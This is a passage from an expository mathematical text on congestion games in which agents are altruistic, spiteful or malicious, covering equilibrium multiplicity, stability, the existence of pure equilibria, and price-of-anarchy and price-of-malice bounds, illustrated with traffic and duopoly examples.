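The harvest game belongs to a different class, in which a few large users divide their use among several options. For such games with linear costs, Milchtaich proved that $P_r$ is concave for every weight $r$ from $-1$ to 1, and that the equilibria are exactly the points where $P_r$ is highest. If $r$ is below 1 and all the costs strictly increase, there is only one equilibrium, and it changes continuously with $r$.

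In the harvest game, the potential with weight $r$ is

$$12(q_1+q_2)-q_1^2-q_2^2-(1+r)\,q_1q_2,$$

and for weights from $-1$ up to but not including 1 its only peak is at $q_1=q_2=12/(3+r)$. Each user takes 4 when selfish and 6 at $r=-1$, with every value in between at the weights in between. Spite makes the equilibrium worse but doesn't add another. At $r=-1$ the cross term vanishes and each user's best harvest is 6 regardless of what the other does. At $r=1$ the potential depends only on the total harvest, so any division of a total of 6 is an equilibrium. That is why the theorem excludes $r=1$ from its uniqueness claim, although the users' combined earnings are the same in all of these equilibria.

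One of Milchtaich's examples behaves similarly. Three users each send one unit of traffic around a ring, by a short path, a long path or both. There is one equilibrium at each weight $r$. When $r$ is $\tfrac13$ or more, all three use only the short path. At lower weights, each sends a share of $(9-r)/(10-4r)$ along the short path, which is 90 per cent at $r=0$ and 71 per cent at $r=-1$.

Milchtaich's range covers any number of users, and his potential shows that a small group has more room. Suppose that $N$ users all shift the same amount of traffic onto a road. The curvature of the potential in that direction is proportional to $-[(1+r)N+(1-r)]$, which is negative as long as

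$$r>-\frac{N+1}{N-1}.$$

The limit is $-3$ for two users and about $-1.22$ for ten, and it approaches the continuum's $-1$ as the number of users grows. A large user who moves traffic onto a busy road delays the rest of its own traffic there, which discourages concentrating traffic on one road even when the user enjoys the others' delay. On two identical roads with cost equal to load, the only equilibrium for two equal users at $r=-2$ is therefore for each to split its traffic evenly. At $r=-4$, the even split is still an equilibrium, but so is both users putting all their traffic on the same road, whichever road that is.

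These results depend partly on the costs being linear. For curved costs, Milchtaich proves uniqueness only for $r \ge 0$, and only if the curvature stays within certain bounds. He also gives a two-user game with a strongly curved cost that has exactly two equilibria at every weight in an interval around zero. The game has both equilibria even when the users are selfish, so spite does not cause the second.

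### Populations with different weights

All of this assumes everyone has the same weight. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) allows altruism to vary between agents. Negative weights fit naturally into its model, but several of its results do not carry over to them directly.

Mixing different types of agents can remove equilibria as well as add them. Hoefer and Skopalik found that a finite game with both selfish agents and pure altruists may have no pure equilibrium, even when each agent uses just one resource. Spite can have the same effect, as in the two-road example when Ann is selfish and Bob has $r=-2$. Ann wants a road to herself. Bob's perceived cost is 1 when he is alone and 0 when he shares a road with Ann, so he wants to be on her road. One of them always wants to switch, so there is no pure equilibrium.

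In a continuum, selfish drivers can partly undo what spiteful ones do. Let a share $s$ of the drivers on the two identical roads have $r=-2$ while the rest are selfish. If the loads are uneven, all the selfish drivers choose the emptier road and all the spiteful ones the fuller road, which is possible only if the spiteful drivers are a majority. When they are a minority, the selfish drivers spread out until the loads are even, and this is the only equilibrium pattern. With a spiteful majority there are three patterns, in which the first road's share is $s$, $\tfrac12$ or $1-s$. At $s=0.8$, in the uneven patterns, each spiteful driver's trip takes 0.8 and each selfish driver's takes 0.2, so the spiteful drivers mostly delay each other.

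Mixing altruists with selfish drivers does not cause this problem on such roads. Yi and Wei studied human drivers who minimise their own travel time alongside autonomous vehicles that minimise everyone's total travel time. They proved that if every link has a cost of the form $ax^k+b$, with the same exponent $k$, the total load on each link is the same at every equilibrium, and only its division between humans and autonomous vehicles can vary. A positive weight makes such a cost rise faster with load, so both groups still avoid crowds.

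### Blocking another road

In the examples so far, spite produced new load patterns by drawing agents together, but it can also drive them apart. In the next example, ten agents choose between two roads that meet at a junction, where traffic on the side road gives way to traffic on the priority road. The priority road is longer and takes 12.5 units of time more than the side road does without delays. Each agent on the priority road delays every agent on the side road by 1 unit, and there is no other congestion.

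A selfish agent always takes the side road, because even if the other nine were all on the priority road, the delay would be 9, which is less than 12.5. So the selfish game has a single equilibrium, with all ten agents on the side road and nobody delayed. Since all the agents do the same thing, swapping their roles doesn't produce another equilibrium.

Now consider a spiteful agent deciding whether to block. Suppose that $q$ of the other nine are already on the priority road. By joining them, the agent incurs the extra 12.5 but avoids a delay of $q$, and it delays the $9-q$ agents left on the side road by 1 each. Its perceived cost changes by

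$$12.5-q+r\,(9-q).$$

At $r=-2$ this equals $q-5.5$. An agent therefore prefers to block if at most five of the others are blocking, and prefers the side road if six or more are. With exactly six blockers, nobody wants to switch, because each blocker sees five others blocking and each of the four agents on the side road sees six. With fewer than six, another agent would join, and with more than six, one would leave. Each of the 210 ways to choose six blockers from the ten agents is an equilibrium.

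The number of blockers depends on the weight:

| Weight $r$ | Agents who block | Pure equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1.4 | 1 | 10 |
| −1.6 | 4 | 210 |
| −2 | 6 | 210 |
| −3 | 8 | 45 |
| −5 | 9 | 10 |

The first agent blocks once the pleasure of delaying nine others outweighs the extra cost of 12.5, which requires a weight below about $-1.39$. This threshold depends on the costs in the example, and a shorter priority road would require less spite. The tenth agent does not block at any weight in the model, because nobody would be left to delay.

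Each new blocker leaves fewer victims for the next, so blocking becomes less attractive as more agents do it. On the two identical roads, by contrast, each driver on a road made it more attractive to the next. At $r=-2$, the two-roads potential is lowest in the middle and peaks at each end, while the junction game's potential rises with each of the first six blockers and falls with each of the remaining four. With selfish agents, the junction potential falls with every added blocker, so its peak is the single assignment with no blockers. Spite moves the peak to six blockers, where 210 assignments share it.

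All 210 equilibria have the same loads and the same total cost, but a blocker loses 12.5, while a blocked agent on the side road loses only 6. Every agent, including the spiteful blockers, would therefore prefer an equilibrium in which somebody else blocks. Identical agents have no obvious way to settle who that should be. They could all randomise. In one equilibrium, each agent blocks with probability $\tfrac{11}{18}$, so on average 5.5 of the other nine block, which makes each agent indifferent between blocking and not blocking.

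Simulated traffic shows signs of the same mechanism. In a network where vehicles on the shorter route have to yield, Psarou and colleagues found one equilibrium when weights were zero or positive and several when they were negative. In Akman and colleagues' simulations, malicious vehicles chose the longest of three routes more often than other types did, apparently because it crosses the human drivers' routes.

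### A positive weight can do it too

Inequity aversion and altruism can also produce several equilibria, so having more than one is not by itself a sign of spite. Milchtaich gives an example with two users and four resources. Each user chooses either the first resource alone or any two of the other three. When a resource has $t$ users, the cost to each is $t+9$ on the first resource, $t+2.5$ on the second, and $2t+1$ on the third and on the fourth.

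In the best outcome, both users take the second resource, one adds the third, and the other adds the fourth. Each then has a cost of $4.5+3=7.5$, for a total of 15. This is an equilibrium at every weight from 0 to 1, and below 0.75 it is the only kind of equilibrium.

When the altruism weight is at least 0.75, there is another kind of equilibrium. One user takes the first resource alone, at a cost of 10, and the other takes the third and fourth, at a cost of 6. The first user could lower its own cost to 8.5 by switching to the second and third resources, but the two would then share the third resource, which would raise the other user's cost to 8. The switch would reduce the first user's cost by 1.5 and increase the other's by 2, so an altruist with a weight of at least $1.5/2=0.75$ stays put. The total cost is 16. Both users would have to move to lower it to 15, and either one moving alone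 would raise it.

Altruism can produce several equilibria even when users can split their traffic. Azad and colleagues computed equilibria for two users on small networks as the users became more cooperative. Over some ranges they found three equilibria, whereas selfish users had only one under the same conditions. They also proved that the equilibrium is unique when the degree of cooperation is low. These results are consistent with Milchtaich's theorem because the scale of cooperation extends to a user who cares only about the other, so it includes weights above 1. In some cases, also, only one user cooperates.

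Two users sharing two identical roads with linear costs have several equilibria when the weight is above 1, meaning that each user cares more about the other's cost than about its own. In one equilibrium, each user takes a different road, and neither moves any traffic across because that would delay the other. The reverse arrangement is also an equilibrium, and so is an even split by both users. The potential has again lost its concavity, this time in the direction in which one user's traffic replaces the other's.

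## Which equilibrium the agents reach

At a weight of $-2$, the two identical roads have two crowded equilibria and an evenly split one. Traffic is unlikely to stay at the even split, because a tiny disturbance moves it away.

Suppose 51 per cent of the drivers take the first road one morning. The perceived cost is then $-0.51$ on the first road and $-0.49$ on the second, so the drivers on the second road want to switch, and each one who does makes the first road more attractive to the rest. If a tenth of those still on the second road switch each day, that road's share falls from 49 per cent to below 5 per cent in 22 days, and the average travel time rises from 0.50 to about 0.91.

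The crowded outcomes are also stable under the same test. If one per cent of the drivers move from the full road to the empty one, their perceived cost is $-0.01$, and they could lower it to $-0.99$ by going back. Every improving move raises the potential, which is lowest at the even split, so traffic moves away from that split and the starting share determines which of the two crowded outcomes it reaches.

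With unequal roads, the dividing line moves. If the second road has an extra fixed cost of 0.5 and $r$ is below $-1.5$, traffic ends up on the faster road whenever that road's starting share is above

$$\frac12+\frac{1}{4(1+r)}.$$

This is a quarter at $r=-2$, three eighths at $-3$ and seven sixteenths at $-5$. As drivers become more spiteful, the starting point matters more and the quality of the roads matters less.

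Temporary events can therefore have permanent effects. Suppose roadworks close the faster road for a week. If the drivers are selfish, they return after it reopens until three quarters of them are using it. If they have a weight of $-2$, they all stay on the slower road, even though the trip takes 1.5 there and would take 1 if they all moved to the faster road together.

### Stability without a learning rule

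Milchtaich uses a definition of stability, called static stability, that depends only on the agents' incentives, so he doesn't have to specify how they learn, as one normally would. The definition supposes that the agents switch from an outcome to a nearby alternative one at a time, in random order. The outcome is stable if, for every nearby alternative, the agents lose on average by switching. It is definitely unstable if, for every nearby alternative, they gain on average. For a continuum of drivers, the average is taken over every share of the population that might already have switched.

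An outcome is an equilibrium if no player gains by being the first to switch. The even split is an equilibrium because the first driver to switch gains nothing, but it is definitely unstable because the drivers who switch later do gain. In a game with a potential, the stable outcomes are exactly the strict local maxima of the potential, and the definitely unstable ones are its strict local minima.

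This fits well with learning by repeated best response, in which agents take turns choosing the option that currently has the lowest perceived cost. Each move raises the potential, so agents who start close enough to a strict peak cannot move to another one.

The fit is worse when all agents respond at once to yesterday's traffic. Selfish drivers on the two identical roads would all switch to yesterday's emptier road, find it full, and keep flipping back and forth forever. Spiteful drivers at $r=-2$ would all choose yesterday's fuller road and settle in a day. In the junction game, where ten agents at the same weight can block a side road by taking a longer priority road, spite causes the flipping instead. Starting from no blockers, all ten decide to block, then each sees nine others blocking and all ten go back. If they take turns, the first six to reconsider become blockers and the process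 stops.

Static stability can also give a different result from a learning rule. Milchtaich (2012), in *Comparative statics of altruism and spite*, considers replicator dynamics, in which choices that earn more than the average become more common. In one variant of rock-paper-scissors, this process reaches the mixed equilibrium from any start that includes all three choices, yet the equilibrium lacks static stability. The two are more consistent in congestion games with a potential, because the replicator process also increases the potential.

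### What stability implies for welfare

Milchtaich shows that whether a population does better as its members become less spiteful depends on the stability of the equilibrium. As $r$ rises, the social payoff rises if the equilibrium is stable and falls if it is definitely unstable. The theorem requires the equilibrium to vary continuously with $r$ and not to remain constant, since the social payoff would then remain constant too.

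When the game has a potential, the reason takes only a few lines. Recall that $P_r=(1-r)P+rf$, where $P$ is the selfish potential and $f$ the total payoff. Take two weights $r<s\le1$, let $y_r$ be the highest point of $P_r$ and let $y_s$ be the highest point of $P_s$. Then

$$(1-s)\big[P_r(y_r)-P_r(y_s)\big]+(1-r)\big[P_s(y_s)-P_s(y_r)\big]=(s-r)\big[f(y_s)-f(y_r)\big],$$

because the terms in $P$ cancel. Neither bracket on the left can be negative, since each compares a maximum with some other point. So $f(y_s)$ is at least as large as $f(y_r)$. At neighbouring minima both brackets have the opposite sign, and the conclusion reverses. Nothing in the argument requires $r$ to be positive.

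The unequal roads show both cases. The table follows the equilibria in which the two roads have the same perceived cost.

| Weight $r$ | Share on the faster road | Stable? | Average travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.38 | no | 0.84 |
| −2 | 0.25 | no | 1.00 |
| −1.6 | 0.08 | no | 1.31 |
| −0.5 | 1 | yes | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.75 | yes | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.63 | yes | 0.72 |

Raising the weight shortens the average trip when the weight is $-0.5$ or higher, but lengthens it between $-3$ and $-1.6$, where weaker spite means that more drivers must take the slower road to balance the two roads. No population would stay at that split for long, so the shorter trips under stronger spite are hardly a reason to favor it.

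The theorem also doesn't cover jumps from one equilibrium to another. Everyone taking the faster road is stable at $r=-2$, with a travel time of 1, while everyone taking the slower road is stable at $r=-1.6$, with a travel time of 1.5. A less spiteful population can therefore be worse off at a stable equilibrium if its starting point leads it to the slower road.

### Two firms and a flat demand curve

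Milchtaich's main example of the perverse case is the two-user game, mentioned earlier, that has two equilibria at every weight around zero. It is a duopoly in which two firms produce the same good at no cost. When their total output is $Q$, the price is

$$\big[(Q+0.4)\ln(Q+1.4)\big]^{-3/2}.$$

In both equilibria the firms produce equal amounts, and solving for them gives these values:

| Weight $r$ | Output per firm, good equilibrium | Profit per firm | Output per firm, bad equilibrium | Profit per firm |
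|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 1.7 | 0.114 | 2.5 | 0.079 |
| 0 | 1.3 | 0.159 | 3.9 | 0.050 |
| 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.268 | 13.4 | 0.015 |

A little altruism changes profits by more than two thirds, raising them at the good equilibrium and cutting them at the bad one. The bad equilibrium exists because the price curve is steep at first and then very flat. Once the market is flooded, extra output barely lowers the price, so a firm whose rival expands does best by expanding too.

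A firm's reaction curve gives its best output for each output of its rival, and equilibria lie where the curve crosses the 45-degree line. Altruism lowers the curve because each firm partly takes into account the harm it does to the other. This reduces output at the good equilibrium, where the curve is flatter than the line, and raises output at the bad equilibrium, where the curve is steeper. The slopes also make the good equilibrium stable and the bad one unstable. If selfish firms start at 3 units each and take turns responding, their output shrinks towards 1.3. If they start at 5 units each, it grows without limit, or until they reach capacity.

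Milchtaich remarks that firms stuck at the bad equilibrium would benefit from a low level of mutual spite. This is true when comparing equilibria, but learning would not take the firms to the new, lower-output equilibrium. If both firms are producing 3.9 units and their weight drops to $-0.01$, the bad equilibrium moves to 2.5, but each firm's best response is to produce more than before, so output moves away from it. If they become slightly altruistic instead, each cuts its output a little, and output keeps falling until it reaches the good equilibrium. Out of equilibrium, then, spite raises output and altruism lowers it, as one would naively expect.

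He also gives a condition that rules out the perverse case. If two identical firms' total revenue is a concave function of their total output, equilibrium profits never fall as $r$ increases from just above $-1$ to 1. The harvest game from the beginning meets this condition because its total revenue, $Q(12-Q)$, is concave. The duopoly does not meet it, because its revenue stays positive but tends to zero as output grows, which is impossible for a concave function.

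### Is there a pure equilibrium to reach?

Every game so far has had an equilibrium. When all agents in a finite game share one weight $r$, the potential $P_r$ guarantees a pure equilibrium for any costs and any $r$, however negative, and agents who improve one at a time always reach one.

Mixed populations are harder to analyze, but Chen and Kempe proved in *Altruism, selfishness, and spite in traffic routing* that an equilibrium exists for a continuum of drivers, even with infinitely many different weights. According to Hoefer and Skopalik, the result also covers partially spiteful drivers.

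For finite games in which every cost has the form $ax+b$, Hoefer and Skopalik found a potential that works for any mixture of weights between 0 and 1. Whether it extends to spite is easiest to see from another direction. Kleer and Schäfer (2017), in *Tight Inefficiency Bounds for Perception-Parameterized Affine Congestion Games*, show that agents with a common weight can be equivalent to selfish agents who pay constant taxes. An agent with weight $r_i$ has a perceived cost of $a[1+(1+r_i)(x-1)]+b$ on a resource with $x$ users. Dividing by $1+r_i$, which changes no choice if $r_i>-1$, gives

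$$ax+\frac{b-r_i\,a}{1+r_i}.$$

This is an ordinary congestion cost plus a fixed charge. At $r_i=-0.5$ the charge is $a+2b$, so the agent acts like a selfish one who faces twice the fixed cost and a toll of $a$. The weight affects only the charge. Rosenthal's argument still holds when charges differ between agents, because no agent's charge depends on what the others do. So a pure equilibrium exists for any mixture of weights above $-1$.

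When an agent's weight is below $-1$, the divisor is negative, and the agent prefers whatever makes the expression largest. If every agent's weight is below $-1$, they all try to increase the same potential instead of decreasing it, so a pure equilibrium still exists. A pure equilibrium can fail to exist only when there are agents on both sides of $-1$. The smallest example is selfish Ann and spiteful Bob, who have no pure equilibrium on the two roads.

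With other cost curves, even an altruist can keep the agents from settling. Hoefer and Skopalik describe two identical resources shared by three selfish agents and one pure altruist. Each user of a resource bears a cost of 4 if it has one user, 8 if it has two, 9 if it has three and 11 if it has four. With two agents on each resource, the total cost is 32. The altruist moves because a three-one division lowers the total to 31. A selfish agent among the three can then reduce its own cost from 9 to 8 by leaving, which restores the two-two division, and the altruist moves again.

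This happens because a second user adds 12 to the total cost on a resource but a third adds only 11, so the altruist sometimes prefers the fuller resource. If costs are convex and each agent uses a single resource, this cannot happen, and a pure equilibrium always exists for weights from 0 to 1. The proof relies on each agent's perceived cost rising with the load, so it also covers negative weights close enough to 0 that the perceived cost still rises. For a cost of $x^2$, this includes any weight down to $-\tfrac12$.

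In networks, convex costs do not guarantee a pure equilibrium. Hoefer and Skopalik proved that, with selfish agents, pure altruists and quadratic costs, deciding whether a network has a pure equilibrium is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every instance. They converted each logical formula into a network that has a pure equilibrium exactly when the formula can be true. The problem is at least as hard if spiteful agents are also allowed, because it still includes these instances. Their proof does not establish how hard the problem is when no agent is altruistic.

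| Type of game | Weights for which a pure equilibrium always exists |
|---|---|
| Continuum of drivers | any mixture, including partial spite |
| Finite, one common weight | any weight |
| Finite, linear costs, mixed weights | all above −1, or all below −1 |
| Finite, convex costs, one resource per agent, mixed weights | 0 to 1, and negative weights if perceived costs still rise with load |
| Finite networks, quadratic costs, mixed weights | no general guarantee |

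When an equilibrium exists, agents may still take a very long time to find it. Hoefer and Skopalik note that for linear costs, the number of improving moves can grow exponentially with the size of the game, even when everyone is selfish.

### What learning leaves open

Many learning algorithms are guaranteed to have no regret, which means that over a long run, an agent using one does about as well on average as it would have done by sticking to the best single choice. This guarantee is useful because it holds whatever the other agents do, but it does little to narrow down which equilibrium results.

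The no-regret guarantee is consistent with several outcomes. With ten agents again on two identical roads, a cost equal to the number of users, and $r=-2$, the perceived cost at load $x$ is $2-x$. Nobody has any regret if all ten always take the same road. Nobody has any regret if they all switch roads together every day either, because each has a perceived cost of $-8$ every day, while an agent who stuck to one road would be alone half the time and average only $-3.5$. The agents also have no regret if each tosses a coin every day, since both roads then have an expected perceived cost of $-3.5$. The total actual cost averages 55 a day with coin tosses, against 100 in the other cases.

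Predicting which equilibrium the agents reach requires knowing the learning rule and the starting point. If the ten agents choose their first road at random and then reconsider one at a time, they all end up on whichever road had the majority at the start. A quarter of the time the first choices are tied, and the first agent to reconsider breaks the tie. Two training runs that differ only in their random seed will therefore end on different roads half the time.

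When the roads are identical, which equilibrium the agents reach doesn't affect the total cost, but it does when the second road has an extra fixed cost of 5. At $r=-2$, if at least three agents start on the faster road, everyone ends up there and the total cost is 100. If two or fewer start there, everyone ends up on the slower road and the total is 150. A random start leads to the slower road with probability 56 in 1,024, or about one run in eighteen. A designer who tested the system ten times would have a 57 per cent chance of never seeing this outcome.

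That designer could know every agent's objective exactly and could have checked that the code implements it. Finding the second outcome, however, requires using that objective to calculate all the stable equilibria, not only the one that a particular run reached. This is easy in a game this small, but in a city network with thousands of vehicles it is hard, and a designer would have to search by starting the agents from deliberately bad positions, such as everyone on the slower road. Changing the objective is more reliable. In this example, having everyone on the slower road is no longer an equilibrium once the weight is above about $-1.56$, so the agents' starting positions no longer matter.

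## How much users lose to spite and malice

On roads where travel time is linear in traffic, selfish drivers spend at most a third more total time than they would under the best traffic pattern. Spiteful drivers can lose more, and their possible loss grows without limit as their common weight approaches $-1$.

### Everyone equally spiteful

The example behind the selfish bound of $\tfrac43$ had a highway with a fixed cost of 1 and a second road whose cost equals its load. Suppose the highway costs only $1+r$, where $r$ is the drivers' common weight, somewhere between $-1$ and 0. The perceived cost of the second road is $(1+r)x$. When everyone is on it, this equals the highway's cost, so nobody gains by switching, and each trip costs 1. The best pattern puts only a share of $(1+r)/2$ on the second road, for a total of $(1+r)(3-r)/4$. The ratio between the two totals is

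$$\frac{4}{(1+r)(3-r)}=\frac{4}{3+2r-r^2}.$$

At $r=-0.5$, everyone stays on the crowded road even though the highway is twice as fast, and their total travel time is 2.29 times the lowest possible.

No nonatomic game with linear costs does worse than these two roads, since *Altruism, selfishness, and spite in traffic routing* gives the same formula as an upper bound. A short argument shows why. Let road $e$ have the cost $a_ex+b_e$, with load $x_e$ at equilibrium and $y_e$ in the best pattern. At equilibrium every driver is on a route with the lowest perceived cost, so moving everybody to the best pattern's routes, at the current perceived costs, could not lower the total:

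$$\sum_e\big[(1+r)a_ex_e^2+b_ex_e\big]\le\sum_e\big[(1+r)a_ex_ey_e+b_ey_e\big].$$

Because a square is never negative, $(1+r)x_ey_e$ is at most $y_e^2+\tfrac14(1+r)^2x_e^2$. Substituting this and collecting the terms in $x_e^2$ gives

$$\frac{(1+r)(3-r)}{4}\sum_e a_ex_e^2+\sum_e b_ex_e\le\sum_e\big(a_ey_e^2+b_ey_e\big).$$

The right-hand side is the lowest possible social cost. The fraction on the left is at most 1, so the left-hand side is at least that fraction of the social cost at equilibrium. At $r=-1$, where drivers no longer mind congestion, the fraction is zero and the inequality no longer limits the social cost at equilibrium. In the example, the highway is then free, but everyone may still be sitting in traffic on the other road.

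When costs are steeper, weaker spite can do more damage. If the second road costs $x^4$ and the highway costs $1+4r$, everyone taking the second road is again an equilibrium. At $r=-0.2$, the total cost is then 7.8 times the lowest possible, whereas with linear costs the ratio at that weight cannot exceed 1.56.

These are worst cases, and users lose far less on many networks. On two identical roads with linear costs, drivers lose nothing at any weight above $-1$, and below $-1$ their total cost is at most twice the optimum.

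### A few large users

For users who can split their traffic, with linear and nonnegative costs, Milchtaich proved that the price of anarchy is at most

$$\frac{1}{1+r}+\frac12$$

for any weight from $-1$ to 1. His proof also gives a tighter bound for a fixed number of users $N$, in which $1+r+(1-r)/N$ replaces $1+r$. At $r=-1$ this is only 1.5 for two users and 5.5 for ten, so the unlimited losses require many users.

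Actual losses can be much smaller than the bound. In Milchtaich's example of three users sending traffic around a ring, the lowest total cost is 9. The total is 9.69 when users are selfish and 11.45 when they have a weight of $-1$. The latter is 27 per cent above the minimum, compared with the 100 per cent allowed by the bound for three users.

Users lose much more in the harvest game. When both users have the same weight $r$, they earn a total of $288(1+r)/(3+r)^2$ at equilibrium. The total falls from 32 when they are selfish ($r=0$) to about 23 at $r=-0.5$ and to zero at $r=-1$, where they take so much that the harvest is worthless.

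### Why altruism can raise the price of anarchy

In finite games with linear costs, where each agent must choose a single bundle, the worst case moves the other way. For weights from 0 to 1 the price of anarchy is

$$\frac{5+4r}{2+r},$$

which rises from 2.5 for selfish agents to 3 for full altruists. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014), in *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy*, showed that the bound covers the outcomes of no-regret learning as well as equilibria.

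A game with three agents shows where the formula comes from. Each agent has a home route, made up of a main road and a side road. Each can instead take a detour along the other two agents' main roads and one of their side roads, and no two detours share a side road. A main road delays each user by the number of agents on it, and a side road delays each user by $s$ times the number of agents on it.

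If all three agents take their home routes, each has a cost of $1+s$. If all three take their detours, every main road has two users and every side road has one, so each agent has a cost of $4+s$. An agent who switches to the home route while the others stay on their detours becomes the third user of a main road and the second user of a side road, at a cost of $3+2s$. When $s=1$, staying on the detour and switching both cost 5, so selfish agents have no reason to switch and can remain on the detours at 2.5 times the lowest total cost.

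For each of the others, going home delays two agents on the main road and one on the side road, while staying on the detour delays only two. At $s=1$ an altruist therefore stays on the detour, and even a slightly spiteful agent goes home. Once one agent has gone home, the other two gain by doing the same. For any weight between $-\tfrac43$ and 0, the best outcome is the only pure equilibrium of this game.

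For other values of $s$, the detours are an equilibrium whenever $s(1+r)\ge1$. The ratio $(4+s)/(1+s)$ is highest at the smallest such $s$, $1/(1+r)$, where it equals $(5+4r)/(2+r)$. The formula therefore takes its value from a different game at each weight, so it doesn't show how agents in a single game would fare if they became more altruistic. In a single game, a higher weight can add a bad equilibrium while leaving the good one in place, as in Milchtaich's example with four resources.

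Chen and colleagues explain the pattern in much the same way. One agent's move can affect many others, so an altruist is more reluctant to move and accepts more outcomes as stable. Some of these are worse than any selfish equilibrium, but some are better. The price of stability, which is the social cost at the best equilibrium divided by the lowest possible one, therefore falls with altruism. Kleer and Schäfer put its worst case at

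$$\frac{\sqrt3+1}{\sqrt3+r},$$

or 1.58 for selfish agents and 1 for full altruists.

The reversal also depends on the network. In the three-agent game, the first agent to go home raises the load on a main road from two to three, although the load in the best outcome is one. Milchtaich showed that more altruism never makes the equilibria worse if agents can always get from one outcome to another by moving one at a time, with every load staying between its starting and final values. Parallel roads between two towns meet this condition. His result assumes weights from 0 to 1 and marginal social costs that don't fall with load.

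### Finite games with spiteful agents

Kleer and Schäfer proved that the formula $(5+4r)/(2+r)$ still holds for mild spite, down to a weight of about $-0.375$. The price of anarchy is lowest at that weight, at 2.155, but the price of stability has risen to 2.013. Mild spite rules out the worst equilibria that selfish agents might reach but makes the best equilibrium worse in some games, so whether a population benefits depends on which equilibrium it would otherwise have reached.

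With stronger spite, crowding dominates here too. Kleer and Schäfer showed that the price of anarchy is at least $4/(3+2r-r^2)$, the same formula as for the continuum, so it goes to infinity as $r$ approaches $-1$. They left its exact value open for $r < -0.375$. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) computed exact values for 20 agents across this range by solving linear programmes. *Price of anarchy in congestion games with altruistic/spiteful players* (2020) then proved an upper bound for sufficiently spiteful agents, which completed the curve of exact values.

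| Weight $r$ | Continuum, linear costs | Splittable traffic, linear costs (upper bound) | Finite game, linear costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1.07 | 1.17 | 2.8 |
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| −0.25 | 1.64 | 1.83 | 2.29 |
| −0.375 | 1.90 | 2.10 | 2.15 |
| −0.5 | 2.29 | 2.5 | at least 2.29 |
| −0.9 | 10.3 | 10.5 | at least 10.3 |
| −1 | unbounded | no bound unless the number of users is fixed | unbounded |

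### One malicious player among selfish drivers

A network of selfish drivers may also carry a small amount of malicious traffic. In the model of Babaioff and colleagues, a single malicious player controls all of this traffic and takes the selfish drivers' routes as given. The price of malice is the percentage rise in the selfish drivers' average delay for each per cent of traffic that turns malicious, when the malicious share is very small.

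Suppose the delay on each of five parallel roads equals its load, and links with no delay let a vehicle drive along all five in turn. Selfish drivers use one road each and spread out evenly, so every road has a load of 0.2. If one per cent of the traffic turns malicious and drives along all five, the load on every road rises to 0.208 and the delay rises by 4 per cent. With $m$ roads and delays proportional to $x^d$, where $x$ is the load, the price of malice is $d(m-1)$. A malicious player therefore does most damage where delay rises steeply with load and one long route overlaps many short ones.

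A malicious player can also leave the game without a pure equilibrium. Suppose two parallel roads each have a delay of $x^2$ when carrying $x$ units of traffic, and there is one unit of selfish traffic and one unit of malicious traffic. Because the delay function is convex, the malicious player does more harm by putting all its traffic on one road than by dividing it. The selfish drivers then move to the other road, the malicious player follows them, and this repeats indefinitely.

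Babaioff and colleagues proved that an equilibrium still exists if the malicious player may randomise, even when the selfish drivers do not. In this example, the malicious player tosses a coin to choose which road gets all its traffic, and the selfish drivers split evenly between the roads. Half the time, a selfish driver shares a road with the malicious traffic and faces a delay of 2.25. Otherwise the delay is 0.25. The average delay is 1.25, compared with 1 if all the traffic were selfish.

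When costs are linear, or curve downwards, concentrating the malicious traffic has no such advantage and a pure equilibrium always exists.

### The windfall of malice

The price of malice can be negative. In one of the networks Babaioff and colleagues describe, selfish drivers arrive sooner when some of the others become malicious.

This network carries traffic from S to T and has two junctions, U and D. The roads from S to U and from D to T each cost half their load. Two outer roads, from S directly to D and from U directly to T, each have a fixed cost of 1 and let traffic bypass one of those roads. Two streets connect U and D, each with a cost equal to its load, and a free link lets a vehicle drive along both in turn.

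With one unit of selfish traffic, everyone goes through the middle, half on each street. The delay is $0.5+0.5+0.5=1.5$. An outer route would also take $1+0.5=1.5$, so nobody switches. This is inefficient because a driver in the middle uses both shared roads, while a driver on an outer route uses only one. In the best pattern, two thirds of the drivers would take the outer routes, and the average delay would be 1.17.

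Now suppose 30 per cent of the traffic is malicious. Whatever the selfish drivers do, malicious traffic does the most harm by using every road whose travel time depends on load, so it goes from S to U, along both streets and on to T. This slows the streets and pushes some of the selfish traffic onto the outer routes.

| | All selfish | 30% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish traffic through the middle | 1 | 0.5 |
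| Selfish traffic on the two outer routes | 0 | 0.2 |
| Load on S–U and on D–T | 1 | 0.9 |
| Load on each street | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Delay for each selfish driver | 1.5 | 1.45 |

With a malicious share of $\varepsilon$, up to 0.6, the delay is $1.5-\varepsilon/6$, so the price of malice is $-\tfrac19$. If the load-dependent costs are polynomials of degree $d$ instead, the price of malice is $-d/9$, so the gain from malice can be arbitrarily large without the network growing.

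The malicious traffic still does harm, since without it the remaining 0.7 units of selfish traffic would have a delay of only 1.05. The windfall exists only relative to the same amount of selfish traffic, which would have done more harm.

The windfall also depends on the malicious player being short-sighted. If that player committed in advance to driving through the middle like everyone else, the selfish drivers would stay there too and the delay would be 1.5 again. An attacker that anticipated the drivers' reactions would do this instead of taking the path that looks most harmful at the moment, so a real network operator shouldn't count on the windfall.

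### Limits on the harm

Chakrabarty, Karande and Sangwan (2009), in *The Effect of Malice on Social Optimum in Linear Load Balancing Games*, studied a malicious player on parallel roads with linear costs, facing a planner who routes all the remaining traffic to minimise its total cost. They proved that the malicious player's best plan is to imitate selfish drivers, and concluded that it does no more harm than selfish drivers making up the same amount of traffic.

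One more unit of malicious traffic on a road with slope $a$ and $y$ units of the planner's traffic raises the planner's cost by $ay$. If the malicious traffic spreads out selfishly, it uses the roads that would have the lowest cost without the planner's traffic. The planner puts more of its own traffic on those roads until its marginal costs are equal, which makes $ay$ highest where the malicious traffic already is. The malicious player therefore cannot gain by moving.

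If a share $\alpha$ of the traffic is malicious, the planner's average cost is at most $1+\alpha/2$ times what it would be if the planner controlled all the traffic. So if a fifth of the traffic is malicious, that cost rises by at most 10 per cent. This bound depends on the roads being parallel. If one extra path runs along all of them in turn, the damage can grow in proportion to the number of roads.

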